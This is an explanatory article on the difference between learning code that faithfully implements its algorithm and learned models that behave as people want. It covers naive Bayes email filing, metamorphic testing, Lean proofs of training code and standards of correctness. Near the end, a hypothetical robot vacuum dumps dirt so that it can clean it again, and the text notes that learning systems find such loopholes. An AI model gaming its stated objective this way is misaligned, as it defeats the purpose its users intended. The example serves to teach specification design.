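# Correct Implementation and Correct Learned Behaviour in Machine Learning

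## How a learned program is made

Machine learning produces software from examples. A person writes a program that derives rules from data, whereas in ordinary programming the person writes the rules directly. A machine learning system therefore contains two pieces of software, the code that does the learning and the rules it derives, and either can be wrong. Correct implementation means that the learning code carries out the procedure its designers intended, and correct learned behaviour means that the resulting program does what people want on the inputs it receives. Most users see only the behaviour, and an engineer who has made sure the code is correct may still know rather little about it.

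*Verification and Validation of AI Software*, a 2016 talk by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, compares a traditional spelling corrector with a machine-learning one. The traditional corrector consists of hand-written rules, such as "i before e, except after c", and takes more than 2,000 lines of code per language. The machine-learning corrector has 21 lines of code and a large file of ordinary text. It counts how often each word occurs in the text. When someone types a word that isn't in the text, it builds every string that one deletion, swap, replacement or insertion of a letter can produce, and returns the candidate that occurs most often in the text. If one change yields no known word, it tries two. The code contains no spelling rules, so everything the corrector gets right about English comes from the file. Some of its mistakes also come from the file. If "recieve" occurs in the text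 even once, the program treats it as a word and doesn't correct it.

### One person's email

Researchers in this area like the example of a filter that learns to file one person's email, because only the owner of the mailbox can judge whether the filing is correct. As *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) puts it, "only you can determine if your email is properly filed."

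Ana has two folders in her email program, Work and Family, and over the past year she has dragged 250 messages into them by hand. Each message together with its folder is a labelled example, and the folder is the message's label. The company that makes the email program has written training code, which turns labelled examples into a filter.

The training code carries out a learning algorithm, a procedure that someone can state in mathematics without writing any code at all. Suppose the company chose naive Bayes, one of the two algorithms that Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, examined. It scores a folder $f$ for a message with features $w_1, \dots, w_m$ (here, words) like this:

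$$P(f \mid w_1,\dots,w_m) = \frac{P(f)\,\prod_j P(w_j \mid f)}{\sum_g P(g)\,\prod_j P(w_j \mid g)}$$

The program scores each folder by multiplying the share of all mail that goes into it by the fraction of its messages in which each word in the message appears. It then divides each score by the total over all folders, so that the scores add up to one, and puts the message in the folder with the highest score. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within a folder, words appear independently of each other. That is false of real mail, but it simplifies the calculation.

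In a small example, the training code receives 200 of Ana's messages, 120 from Work and 80 from Family, and the filter uses only two words. "Invoice" appears in 30 of the Work messages and 2 of the Family ones. "Dinner" appears in 6 of the Work messages and 20 of the Family ones. The training code stores six numbers: 0.6 and 0.4 for the folders, 0.25 and 0.025 for "invoice", and 0.05 and 0.25 for "dinner". Those numbers, with a short routine that multiplies them, are the learned model. A realistic filter would store thousands of numbers and a large neural network stores billions, but training code produces them from data in the same way.

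Training chooses a model's numbers by raising or lowering a quantity called the objective. For naive Bayes, the objective is the probability that the model gives to the labelled examples taken together, and the counted fractions make that probability as high as possible. Most algorithms cannot find their numbers by counting. Training code for a neural network usually starts from arbitrary numbers and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction lowers a measure of error on the examples. The message-sorting prototype in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) uses a support vector machine, which treats each message as a point in space and looks for the boundary that separates the categories by the widest margin. In Ana's case, the objective refers to 200 old messages, the only examples the training code has.

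Ana's sister then emails her about their parents' anniversary dinner and attaches the restaurant's invoice. For Work the multiplication gives 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0075, and for Family it gives 0.4 × 0.025 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The filter puts the message in Work, with a score of 75 percent, but Ana wanted it in Family.

She drags the message into that folder, which gives the system a 201st labelled example. The training code runs again and changes the stored numbers slightly, so the same message may land in a different folder next week. Kulesza and colleagues describe this retraining as equivalent to automatically generating a new program. Groce and colleagues likewise treat a retrained classifier (a model that assigns labels) as a different program, and assume that tests of the old one do not carry over.

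### Two programs and two questions

People wrote the training code. It reads labelled messages and puts out a model. Nobody wrote the model, at least not in the sense of deciding that "invoice" should count ten times as heavily towards Work as towards Family, yet the model reads inputs and puts out answers as any other program does. Groce and colleagues say of a classifier that it is the output of a hand-written program and "also a program in its own right." (The routine that multiplies the stored numbers is hand-written too, so a check of the code has to cover it along with the training code.)

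Code has implementation correctness if it carries out the algorithm. The code in the story above does, because every count, fraction and product is what naive Bayes prescribes. It would not if a programmer had divided the 30 "invoice" messages by 200 where the formula calls for 120. A model has behavioural correctness if it files the mail properly, judged against a standard, which here is Ana's own judgement. It fails to do so on the anniversary message. A programmer could check the code without ever having heard of Ana, but checking the filing requires either Ana herself or a record of her decisions.

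Engineers have an older pair of terms, verification and validation, which do not match these two questions exactly. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, an explicit statement of what it must do. Validation is checking that a system which meets its specification does what people need. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the usual mnemonic: "Did I build the system right?" for verification and "Did I build the right system?" for validity.

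Both code and models can be verified and validated. Ana's company could write down a requirement for the model, such as that mail from her manager never goes to Family, and verify the model against it. It could also validate the choice of algorithm, since naive Bayes may be a poor choice for her even if it is implemented flawlessly. The practical difference is that the code comes with a specification, the formula, while "properly filed" usually has none.

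A test also needs something to decide whether an output is right. Software engineers call this the test oracle, and it can be a known answer, a second program or a person. For the stored fractions in the two-word filter, a person could be the oracle by counting messages. Counting by hand is unrealistic with tens of thousands of examples and hundreds of features, so methods of testing code need an alternative. Ana is the oracle for the filing of new mail. Groce and colleagues also treat the user as the oracle in their definitions. A test case is an input together with the label that the classifier gives it, a test is the user's explicit decision that the label is right or wrong, and a failure is a test in which the user decides the label is wrong.

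A fault is what someone must correct to remove a failure. In ordinary software, it is faulty or missing code, but no such code caused the anniversary message to be misfiled. Groce and colleagues therefore define a fault by the corrections available to the user. It may be a wrong label, a missing kind of example, a word with too little weight or a rule that nobody added. Ana can only refile messages, so for her the fault is a shortage of examples. After she moves the message to Family, an identical message's Family score rises from 25 to 34 percent, but the program still files it under Work. The program files it under Family only after four such corrections, when the score reaches 53 percent.

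Ana cannot check every message, so developers commonly use her past decisions instead. She is still the oracle, but indirectly, through the decisions she made last year. Of her 250 labelled messages, 50 were kept out of training as held-out data. The developers have the model file these 50 without seeing the labels, then compare its choices with Ana's. If 44 match, the model is 88 percent accurate on that sample, which is within the range of about 80 to 90 percent that Kulesza and colleagues (2011) gave for a good assistant of this kind.

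### Words that change meaning between the fields

In *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications* (2007), Murphy, Kaiser and Arias warned that several everyday terms mean very different things to software engineers and machine-learning experts. Three of these terms cause most of the confusion on this topic.

| Word | To a software engineer | To a machine-learning researcher |
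|---|---|---|
| Model | A simplified description of a system, for reasoning about it | The thing that training produces |
| Testing | Running a program on chosen inputs to find failures | Applying a trained model to data it has not met, often to measure accuracy |
| Validation | Checking that a system does what people need | Scoring a model on data, often in order to tune the training |

Even people who know that engineers and machine-learning researchers use "validation" differently can switch between the two senses. Murphy and Kaiser used it in a machine-learning sense in 2007, for accuracy on the training data with the labels removed. Three years later, as co-authors of Xie and colleagues, they used the engineer's sense. The EU's AI Act follows the researchers' usage. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe validation data as data for evaluating a trained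 system and tuning the settings it does not learn, and testing data as data for an independent evaluation afterwards. A company can therefore report truthfully that it has "validated" Ana's filter when it has only compared a few settings on old mail. It has not yet begun validation in the engineer's sense, which concerns whether the filter serves her. "Scoring on held-out data" is a clumsier but unambiguous phrase for what the company did.

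### Where the distinction comes from

Murphy, Kaiser and Arias were working at Columbia University on software that a company had commissioned to predict which of its devices would fail next. Nobody knew the right answers in advance, which was the reason for writing the software, and so there was no reliable oracle. They noticed a gap in what others had done about this. Plenty of researchers had applied machine learning to software testing, and hardly anyone had gone the other way. The popular toolkits helped developers compare the quality of results but did not check whether the implementations were correct. A mathematical proof that an algorithm is optimal did not help either, because it leaves open whether a given program implements the algorithm. So Murphy and colleagues tested the code of two ranking algorithms, and explicitly set aside whether an algorithm "learns well". (They did add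 that an application should fulfil its users' expectations, though nearly all of their tests compare a program with its algorithm.)

Xie and colleagues then separated the properties they used for testing from those they used for validation. The testing properties must hold in any correct implementation of a given algorithm, so a violation proves a defect in the code. The validation properties are only ones that people would expect of a classifier, so a violation may come from a defect or from the algorithm working as designed.

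A group at Oregon State University approached the problem from the user's side. Kulesza and colleagues described an expert who writes the learning algorithm, tests it to his or her satisfaction, runs it on some initial data and ships the resulting assistant. The assistant keeps learning on the user's desktop, and each new version is a program that the expert has never seen and only the user is there to test. Three years later, Groce and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote that a classifier can fail even though the algorithm that generated it is correctly implemented. They attributed these failures to ordinary causes such as noisy or unrepresentative training data. Their experiments tested ways to find the failures with little effort from the user.

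The idea entered writing on AI safety through formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. Russell and colleagues treated proving that code implements a learning algorithm as a standard problem, and distinguished it from the harder problem of being confident that a learning system will come to meet its design criteria in realistic conditions. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and Sadigh (2016) explained where the usual methods have difficulty. A verifier takes a description of the system, a description of its environment and a property to prove, and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. The system is ordinarily something definite, like a circuit or a C program, but a learning system changes as new data come in. The property can also be hard to specify, and they asked what the specification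 would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects.

Richard Mallah discussed this in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey of research topics for a conference. Mallah wrote that because data determine so much of the behaviour of machine-learning software, verifying it requires provably correct implementations not only of the algorithms "but also of the models they learn". He cited Seshia and Sadigh, who had been more cautious. They thought it might be unnecessary to specify a learned component formally, and preferred to specify the behaviour of the whole system, for instance that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Mallah also said that the algorithms should be correct with respect to their specifications, but did not say what the models should be measured against.

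## What a correct implementation is and how it is tested

Training code needs some data, some settings (how many neighbours to consult, say, or how many passes to make over the examples) and a random seed, the number that fixes every "random" choice a program makes. An implementation is correct if, for any data $D$, settings $s$ and seed $r$ that the algorithm allows, the code returns the model that the algorithm prescribes, within a numerical tolerance. With $A$ for the algorithm and $C$ for the code:

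$$C(D, s, r) \approx A(D, s, r) \quad \text{for all permitted } D, s, r$$

The routine that runs the trained model on new inputs must meet the same standard. The definition does not cover how well the model performs, so a faithful implementation of a bad algorithm is still correct.

The tolerance is there because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Seeds cause more trouble because many algorithms require random starting weights but don't prescribe a random number generator, so two correct programs can produce different models from the same seed. For these algorithms, the definition has to apply to the distribution of results over many seeds. Errors in that distribution are hard to see. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) point out in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal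 Mathematics* that some errors only distort the distribution of a random quantity, and that a developer may have to write a special statistical test to notice them.

### When the algorithm leaves something out

The definition assumes that the algorithm prescribes one answer. Murphy and colleagues found that it often doesn't.

One of the two algorithms they tested, MartiRank, ranks devices by how likely they are to fail. In round $N$ of training, it cuts the list of past devices into $N$ segments, each with an equal share of the failures. It sorts each segment by every attribute in turn, in ascending and descending order, and keeps the sort that best brings the failures to the top. The model is the record of the cuts and chosen sorts.

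Many devices in the company's data had identical values for an attribute, and the pseudocode didn't say which of two tied devices should come first. A "stable" sort leaves ties in their original order, while an unstable one may reorder them. Murphy and colleagues built data sets on which a stable sort would give a perfect ranking, ran the program, and found that its sort was unstable.

This behaviour reflects a gap in the specification rather than a bug as defined above, because the pseudocode allows either order. The developers agreed that a stable sort would be preferable, since it makes results repeatable, and Murphy and colleagues replaced the routine. If the developers had written that preference into the pseudocode first, the old routine would have become a bug even with its code unchanged.

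The pseudocode didn't mention negative labels either. The program accepted them without complaint and returned obviously wrong rankings. A device can't fail minus one times, so this did no harm in the intended use, but other applications label their examples −1 and +1. (Murphy and colleagues also found a bug that nobody would argue about. The program crashed on data with many attributes, because code that belonged to one option ran even when that option was off.)

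SVM-Light, an implementation of the support vector machine, is a harder case. In theory, the order of the training examples makes no difference, because only one boundary has the widest margin. But when Murphy and colleagues shuffled the examples, SVM-Light produced different models with two of the three kernels they tried. (A kernel is a formula that measures how alike two examples are.) This happened even when no two values in the data were equal, so ties could not explain it. A researcher who knew the program explained that the differences come from how SVM-Light saves time. It solves the problem in chunks rather than all at once, merges the results and stops when further improvement falls below a threshold.

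Murphy and colleagues counted this as a deviation from the specification. That is right if the specification is the mathematical problem of finding the widest margin, but the program is correct if the specification is the chunked procedure with its stopping rule. Allowing a numerical tolerance doesn't settle the matter, because someone still has to choose which quantity it applies to. Two boundaries can have almost equal margins and still rank devices differently, and the models in this test did rank the same data differently. SVM-Light might therefore pass a tolerance on the margin but fail one on the ranking. Anyone who reports a bug in training code has to name both the specification that the code should follow and the quantity that has to match.

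### Programs without an answer key

Even with a complete specification, a tester usually can't say what training code should output. This makes it one of the "non-testable programs" that the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about in 1982. The output may be thousands of numbers, and Ben Braiek and Khomh note in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that there is no oracle for checking whether they are right. They add that engineers sometimes misunderstand the formulas they are translating from pseudocode into code, which can cause errors that an oracle could catch.

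A wrong answer from a trained model is weak evidence of a bug in the code. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, observe that a tester can't report a bug just because a classifier mislabelled one picture, since nobody expects it to be right every time. The cause might be poor training data, a poor choice of model, an unlucky training run or a bug. In their experience, people almost always blame the data and collect more, which is wasted effort if the code is at fault.

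Selsam and colleagues give an example from Theano, a machine-learning library that had been in development for almost a decade. A user reported a model whose error kept spiking midway through training. The team ran experiments and compared the model's behaviour with that of other systems before agreeing that the library probably had a bug. When Selsam and colleagues wrote, nobody had found the cause or knew which other models it affected.

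### Data with known answers, and second versions

Testers can work without an oracle by building data so simple that the correct answer is obvious. Murphy and colleagues made a small table, labelled each example 1 if its first attribute was below a certain number and 0 otherwise, and added two columns of random noise. A correct support vector machine should rank the 1s above the 0s, and SVM-Light did so with all three kernels.

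Then they gave every example a different label, equal to its first attribute plus one. The linear and radial kernels again produced the perfect ranking, but the polynomial kernel did so only after they removed the noise columns. They concluded that data which is predictable for one kernel may not be for another, rather than that the polynomial code was wrong. That conclusion is reasonable, but it exposes the method's weakness, which is that a failed test can mean either that the code is wrong or that the tester misjudged what the algorithm would do.

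Another way to test an implementation is to write the program twice and compare the results. MartiRank existed in Perl and in a faster C version, and the two disagreed on data with missing values. The Perl sort relied on comparisons being transitive (if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C). That fails when B is missing, so the sort put even the known values in the wrong order. Testers can also compare a program with an older version of itself. After a developer moved some repeated code into a subroutine, the new version produced different models from the old one, and Murphy and colleagues traced the difference to an overwritten variable.

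Testing a program by comparing it with another implementation requires a second version, which often doesn't exist. When one does exist, the two may agree because they contain the same mistake. The same people may have written both, and Xie and colleagues cite older research on how even separate teams tend to make the same kinds of mistake.

### Testing by changing the input

Doubling every number in a list doubles its standard deviation. A tester can use this fact to check a program that calculates standard deviations without knowing the correct answer, by running it on a list and on the doubled list and checking that the second result is twice the first. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. Tsong Yueh Chen, who also co-authored the paper by Xie and colleagues, proposed this testing method with two others in 1998.

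Nearest-neighbour classification is simple enough to work through by hand. To classify a new item, the program measures its distance to every labelled example and takes a vote among the $k$ closest. Suppose Ana's email program describes each message by two features, its number of recipients and its number of exclamation marks, and uses $k = 1$. She has an old Work message at (6, 1) and an old Family message at (2, 4). A new message arrives at (3, 1).

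$$d_{\text{Work}} = \sqrt{(6-3)^2 + (1-1)^2} = 3 \qquad d_{\text{Family}} = \sqrt{(2-3)^2 + (4-1)^2} \approx 3.16$$

The Work message is closer, so the new one goes to Work. Now multiply every number by ten, in the old messages and the new one. The distances become 30 and 31.6, and the answer is still Work. It has to be, whatever the data, because a common factor $c$ comes out of the square root:

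$$\sqrt{\sum_j (c\,a_j - c\,b_j)^2} = |c| \sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - b_j)^2}$$

Every distance grows by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If a program's answer changes under this test, and neither rounding nor an exact tie is the cause, the program has a bug. The tester can find it without knowing that Work was the right answer.

Multiplying only the recipient counts by ten changes the new message's label from Work to Family, because the distance to the Work message is then 30 and the distance to the Family message is $\sqrt{10^2 + 3^2} \approx 10.4$. The code is still correct, and code that returned Work here would be wrong.

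If the stated algorithm normalises the features first, however, a changed answer would reveal a bug. A common way to normalise is to rescale each feature so that its smallest value among the stored examples becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. The Work message is then at (1, 0), the Family message at (0, 1) and the new message at (0.25, 0). The new message is 0.75 from the Work message and about 1.03 from the Family message, so it goes to Work. Multiplying the recipients by ten changes nothing because the rescaling cancels the factor of ten.

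It is therefore easy to state a relation slightly wrong. Xie and colleagues state their scaling relation for "any subset of features", but their proof for nearest neighbours multiplies every feature by the same factor. Without normalisation the broader claim is false, as Ana's message shows, and a tester who relied on it would report bugs in correct code.

A relation can also be true and still miss a bug. One of the defects that Xie and colleagues planted in their experiments made the distance routine overwrite its running total instead of adding to it, so only the last feature counted. For Ana's new message, that feature is exclamation marks, and the distances are 0 to Work and 3 to Family. Multiplying everything by ten gives 0 and 30, so the answer is still Work and the broken program passes. But if a tester swaps the two columns, recipients come last, the distances become 3 and 1, and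 the answer changes to Family. This exposes the bug, because column order doesn't affect a correct program's answer. In the experiment, reordering the features exposed this defect in about 8 percent of the trials, and scaling never did.

Naive Bayes, the algorithm in Ana's actual filter, has useful relations of its own. A tester can take a message that contains "dinner" and add a word that occurs in every message Ana has received. That word carries no information, so correct code multiplies both folders' scores by 1, and Family stays at 77 percent. Suppose a programmer had instead divided the word counts by all 200 messages rather than by the number of messages in each folder. The faulty code would multiply Work by 0.6 and Family by 0.4, and Family would drop from 69 to 60 percent. The message would still go to Family, so the test reveals the fault only if the tester compares the scores as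 well as the folders.

### Necessary and merely expected

Xie and colleagues listed eleven relations that people would expect a classifier to satisfy and asked which ones a correct implementation must satisfy. They found that five of the eleven are not necessary in general for nearest neighbours.

Deleting a folder can move a message between the remaining folders even when the code is correct. Suppose the seven messages closest to a new one are three from Work, two from Family and two from Newsletters, so the new message goes to Work. If Ana then deletes the Newsletters folder, the next two closest messages join the vote, and if both are from Family, Family wins by four votes to three. Ana might well find this odd, but the code has followed the algorithm. It couldn't happen with $k = 1$, or with naive Bayes, where deleting a folder changes the shares of the remaining folders by the same factor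 and so keeps their order. Checking that a deletion doesn't move messages between the remaining folders can therefore test the code for one algorithm but only people's expectations for another.

They then tried the relations on Weka, a popular open-source toolkit that other scientific software relies on, using small sets of random data. The nearest-neighbour code broke none of the necessary relations but broke four of the expected ones, mostly because of how it settled ties. It chose whichever label came first in its list, so renaming the labels could change the answer.

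Weka's naive Bayes code broke several necessary relations, for three main reasons:

- It rounded each feature to multiples of the average gap between values. With the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10 the gap is 2.67, and the program could no longer tell apart numbers that rounded to the same multiple. It also lost very small probabilities by subtracting them from 1.
- It added one to the count of every label. In a set of eight examples with six possible labels, a label that never occurred got a probability of 1/14 instead of 0, and on small data sets the program sometimes predicted a label that it had never seen.
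- It settled ties by list order here too.

Xie and colleagues call these defects. The rounding and the lost digits are hard to defend. Adding one to the counts, though, is a well-known correction that keeps a program from treating everything it hasn't yet seen as impossible, and Weka applied it on purpose. Whether it is a defect depends on whether the code is compared with the plain formula or the corrected one, and, as in the SVM-Light dispute, we can't settle that by examining the code. Xie and colleagues suggested making the correction optional.

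To find out how many bugs the relations would catch, they had a tool plant small errors in Weka, such as a swapped arithmetic operator, and ran 300 random inputs through each faulty copy. They adjusted the settings so that every relation they used was necessary. The relations exposed 19 of 24 faulty nearest-neighbour programs and 20 of 26 faulty naive Bayes programs. Of the eleven that escaped, seven had errors that these tests had no way of revealing. Without those seven, the rate is about 90 percent for both algorithms. (Some of the same errors hardly affected accuracy.)

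That is a good result, but it took many trials. On average, a single pair of inputs revealed a violation less than 4 percent of the time for nearest neighbours and about 11 percent for naive Bayes. The choice of relation also matters. Scaling every feature caught none of the nearest-neighbour errors and 18 of the naive Bayes ones.

### Trying it on a deep network

Dwarakanath and colleagues used the method to test two official example programs for image recognition. One, from the library scikit-learn, uses a support vector machine to classify handwritten digits. The other, from Google's TensorFlow, trains a residual network, a type of deep neural network, to sort small colour photographs into ten classes.

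For the support vector machine, they could prove their relations from the formulas. For example, rearranging the 64 pixels the same way in every image changes nothing, because the kernel only adds up one term per pixel. Another relation, which SVM-Light broke, is that the order of the training examples makes no difference. In arguing for this relation, they assume that the program solves the optimisation problem properly.

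Proof was harder for the deep network. One relation swaps the colour channels, so that the network is trained and tested on images with red where blue should be. The first layer multiplies each colour by a weight and adds up the results, so swapping the weights along with the colours gives the same sum, and an equally good network must exist. But training starts from the same random weights as before and then changes them differently, so it isn't guaranteed to reach that network. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore used experiments instead. They trained networks with bug-free code on several data sets, measured how much the error on test images varied between colour orders, and found a largest standard deviation of 4.8. They then counted a bug as caught if the standard deviation exceeded 9. In the terms of Xie and colleagues, this relation is only an expected one, so a large violation is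 strong evidence of a bug but doesn't prove it.

Two further relations were exact. The program normalises each image before classifying it, so multiplying all the pixels of a test image by a constant can't affect the result, and neither can normalising the image beforehand. These tests need no retraining, so they take very little compute.

They planted errors with an automatic tool and discarded those that crashed the program, had no effect on its output or only changed a setting such as the learning rate. The relations caught 20 of the remaining 28, or 71 percent. This overstates how well the method works, because 12 of the 28 were the same mistake. These 12 were in the digit reader and came from six edits, each tried with two kernels, that all made the program read the labels from the wrong column. The relations caught all 12. In the deep network, they caught 8 of the 16 errors that remained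 from the 459 planted.

The relations caught none of the four errors that altered the network's architecture, such as one that padded the image data wrongly and so gave the network extra adjustable weights. A network with the wrong architecture still works, and it handles swapped colours about as well as the right one. Leaving out the changed settings also matters, because code that silently uses the wrong learning rate is incorrect by the definition above.

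With a fixed seed, the program in the experiment gave identical results every time on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics processor (GPU), the hardware that normally trains deep networks. Nvidia's own software was apparently the cause. The researchers therefore used ordinary processors and a tenth of the images, and still needed 392 training runs and 163 days of computing time. They left open whether the results would hold on a GPU.

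### Proving training code correct

All of these tests try only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad to find out whether such proofs were practical for machine learning. They used Lean, a language for writing programs, stating theorems about them and constructing proofs that a small, heavily scrutinised program checks.

Their toy example shows how a failed proof reveals a bug. A programmer needs the derivative of $\log(1 + e^x)$ and writes $1/(1 + e^x)$. When the programmer tries to prove that this is right, Lean works through the rules of calculus and stops at a remaining goal:

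$$\frac{1}{1 + e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1 + e^x}$$

This is false for nearly every $x$, so the proof fails. The right-hand side is also the formula the programmer should have used.

Training a neural network depends on derivatives like this one. The gradient tells the program in which direction to adjust each weight, and backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating it. Certigrad handles networks that make random choices as they run, where the loss (the error that training reduces) is an average over those choices. The program can only sample some of them, so its gradients are estimates. For a network $g$ with weights $\theta$ and random values $X$, the main theorem reads:

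$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{bprop}(g, \theta, X)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(g, X)\right]$$

This means that the code's estimates are right on average. Correctness over many seeds is awkward to test, but the proof establishes it for every network that meets the theorem's conditions, which are mostly that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. Work on the proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that Certigrad's developers had written to speed up the calculation. In a trial against TensorFlow, Certigrad trained the same model equally well but took 7 percent longer.

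Selsam and colleagues acknowledged three limits of their verification. The theorem concerns real numbers with infinitely many digits, but the running program uses floating-point numbers, which "technically invalidates the specification". The program also uses a library called Eigen for matrix arithmetic, which they did not verify. Finally, they assumed the standard facts of calculus instead of proving them. This is risky because a wrongly stated assumption can make the whole proof worthless. For example, anyone who assumes that $x/x = 1$ without excluding zero can prove that $0 = 1$, and from that can prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. Dwarakanath and colleagues also objected that the method can't show whether the specification itself is right.

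Work of this kind has become more common recently. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) describes the training of a simple layered network as a theory in formal logic, with support in Lean. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) covers two older types of network. The 2026 projects are much closer to the software people use.

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) describe a system for defining, training and analysing networks in Lean with commands modelled on PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. They proved that backpropagation returns the exact derivative for any network built from supported operations, provided that the derivative rule for each operation is correct. That theorem, too, is about real numbers. For floating-point arithmetic, they wrote a bit-level model of 32-bit numbers in Lean and proved that its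 basic operations round correctly as long as nothing overflows. The model is slow to run. One step in designing a controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. The system can also train networks quickly on a GPU, but the proofs don't cover the GPU routines, and George and colleagues explicitly assume that those routines agree with the theory.

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a book forthcoming from Apress, goes further towards the hardware. It proves that the gradients of entire networks are correct, including those of modern image classifiers. A small program prints the GPU instructions directly from the object the theorems describe, so there is no separate hand-written version that could differ from the mathematics. For two of the networks, this covers a whole training step, from the prediction to the updated weights. The book does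 not prove that the printed text means what it should, that the compiler translates it faithfully, or that 32-bit arithmetic is close enough to real numbers. It relies on tests for these, including a comparison with a second version that uses a different compiler. On a small digit classifier, the two versions' losses after one step agreed to about two parts in ten million.

The book also has theorems about rounding, but they are far from replacing measurement. For that small classifier, one theorem guarantees that rounding shifts the raw output scores by no more than 5,100, while the largest shift the author measured was 0.000016. The guarantee is sound but far too loose to reassure anyone about a particular answer. Both projects are also limited by a function that many networks use, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. It has no derivative at exactly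 zero, so the theorems need an extra condition to rule that point out. In the author's measurements, rounding never pushed a value across zero in 29.5 million chances.

### What a pass is worth

Passing one of these checks supports a fairly specific claim, usually narrower than "the code is correct".

| Check | What a pass entitles one to say |
|---|---|
| Data with a known answer | The code gives the prescribed result on these data sets. |
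| Agreement between separate versions | On these inputs, any remaining mistake is one that the versions share. |
| Necessary metamorphic relations | None of the input pairs tried has shown the code to contradict its algorithm. |
| Expected metamorphic relations | The program did not surprise its users in these particular ways. (A failure would need investigating before anyone called it a bug.) |
| Machine-checked proof | The theorem holds for every input that meets its conditions, in the arithmetic that it describes. |

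A proof supports by far the strongest claim, but only about what the theorem says. Someone could prove in Lean that Ana's filter computes naive Bayes exactly for every possible mailbox. The filter would still put the invoice for her parents' anniversary dinner in Work, with a score of 75 percent, because that is the correct naive Bayes score.

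## What correct learned behaviour is

The naive Bayes formula and Ana give different answers for the anniversary message, so "the model behaves correctly" is an incomplete claim without a stated standard. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around learned models, insists on asking "Correct with regard to what?"

A learned model has behavioural correctness if it does what people want of it, by a named standard, on the inputs it meets in use. Many standards judge one output at a time. For these, let $S(x)$ be the set of outputs that the standard accepts for an input $x$. A model $m$ is strictly correct if

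$$m(x) \in S(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ that it meets in use}$$

Few learned models manage that, so people usually settle for a weaker condition that tolerates a share $\varepsilon$ of errors:

$$P\big(m(x) \in S(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here the probability is over the inputs the model receives in use. The choice of $S$ often makes a bigger difference than the value of $\varepsilon$, which developers argue about a lot.

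### Passing one standard and failing the next

Agreement with the training labels is the easiest standard to check, but a program can meet it by memorising them. Suppose a filter stores Ana's 200 training messages with their folders. It puts any message it has stored in the same folder as before, and everything else in Work. It agrees with all 200 training labels, but if 30 of the 50 held-out messages belong in Work, it files only 60 percent of the 50 correctly.

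A low error rate on held-out data rules out the memoriser but not other useless programs. Kästner's lecture *Model Quality 1* gives an example with 10,000 people, five of whom have cancer. A program that always answers "no cancer" is right about 9,995 of them, or 99.95 percent, but misses all five cancers. Guessing at random is right only about half the time but finds three of the five. A hospital with a written requirement to find at least four cancers in five would reject the first program despite its accuracy.

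A second count on the same data reveals the problem in that example, but not in every case. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, a 2023 manifesto, reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers compared scans of infected patients with a commonly used collection of chest scans that all came from children. The resulting programs distinguished adults from children. Held-out scans from the same two sources would not have exposed this, because the uninfected patients in them were also children.

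A model can also meet a written requirement and still annoy its user. Ana's company required that mail from her manager never go to Family. Suppose the filter meets this requirement, and Ana then takes a job under her aunt, who writes to her about Christmas. The filter puts the message in Work, as required, but Ana thinks that is wrong.

Ana's own judgement isn't a final test of correct behaviour either. Suppose her sister writes on a Tuesday that their father is in hospital. The filter puts the message in Family, where Ana would agree it belongs, but she reads that folder only at weekends, so she doesn't find out until Saturday.

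People probably care most about good consequences, but this is the hardest standard to apply. Consequences depend on things outside the model, such as Ana's reading habits, and often nobody knows them until afterwards. Developers use the other standards largely because they can check them sooner. Meeting one of the five standards doesn't guarantee meeting the easier ones. For example, a filter that pleases Ana today may disagree with labels she gave last year, because she has changed her mind.

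### Assumptions and requirements

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a claim that someone has verified about a system. If the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$:

$$\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$$

A claim of this kind can be true, with a flawless proof, and the system can still disappoint in two ways.

The assumption $\varphi$ can be false in the real world, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Kästner's lecture mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded after launch because its software, though it worked as specified, received inputs outside the specified range. He lists this under wrong specifications. In the terms of Russell and colleagues, $\varphi$ was false, since it was the assumption about what inputs would arrive.

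The other is that $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues take their example from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. Someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot is able to empty its container. It cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back out and cleans it up again, over and over. With 10 grams of dirt in the room, a robot that cleans once and stops has cleaned up 10 grams, while one that goes round ten times has cleaned up 100. It does ten times better by the stated requirement, and for much of that time the floor is dirty. The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. (Learning systems can find such loopholes without anyone pointing them out.)

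It can be hard to tell which part is at fault. The rule about Ana's manager was sensible as long as none of her managers was a relative. Russell and colleagues distinguish this case, in which meeting $\psi$ does harm only because $\varphi$ has failed, from one in which the requirement was mistaken all along. The difference affects whether the company should keep the rule and check for relatives or drop the rule.

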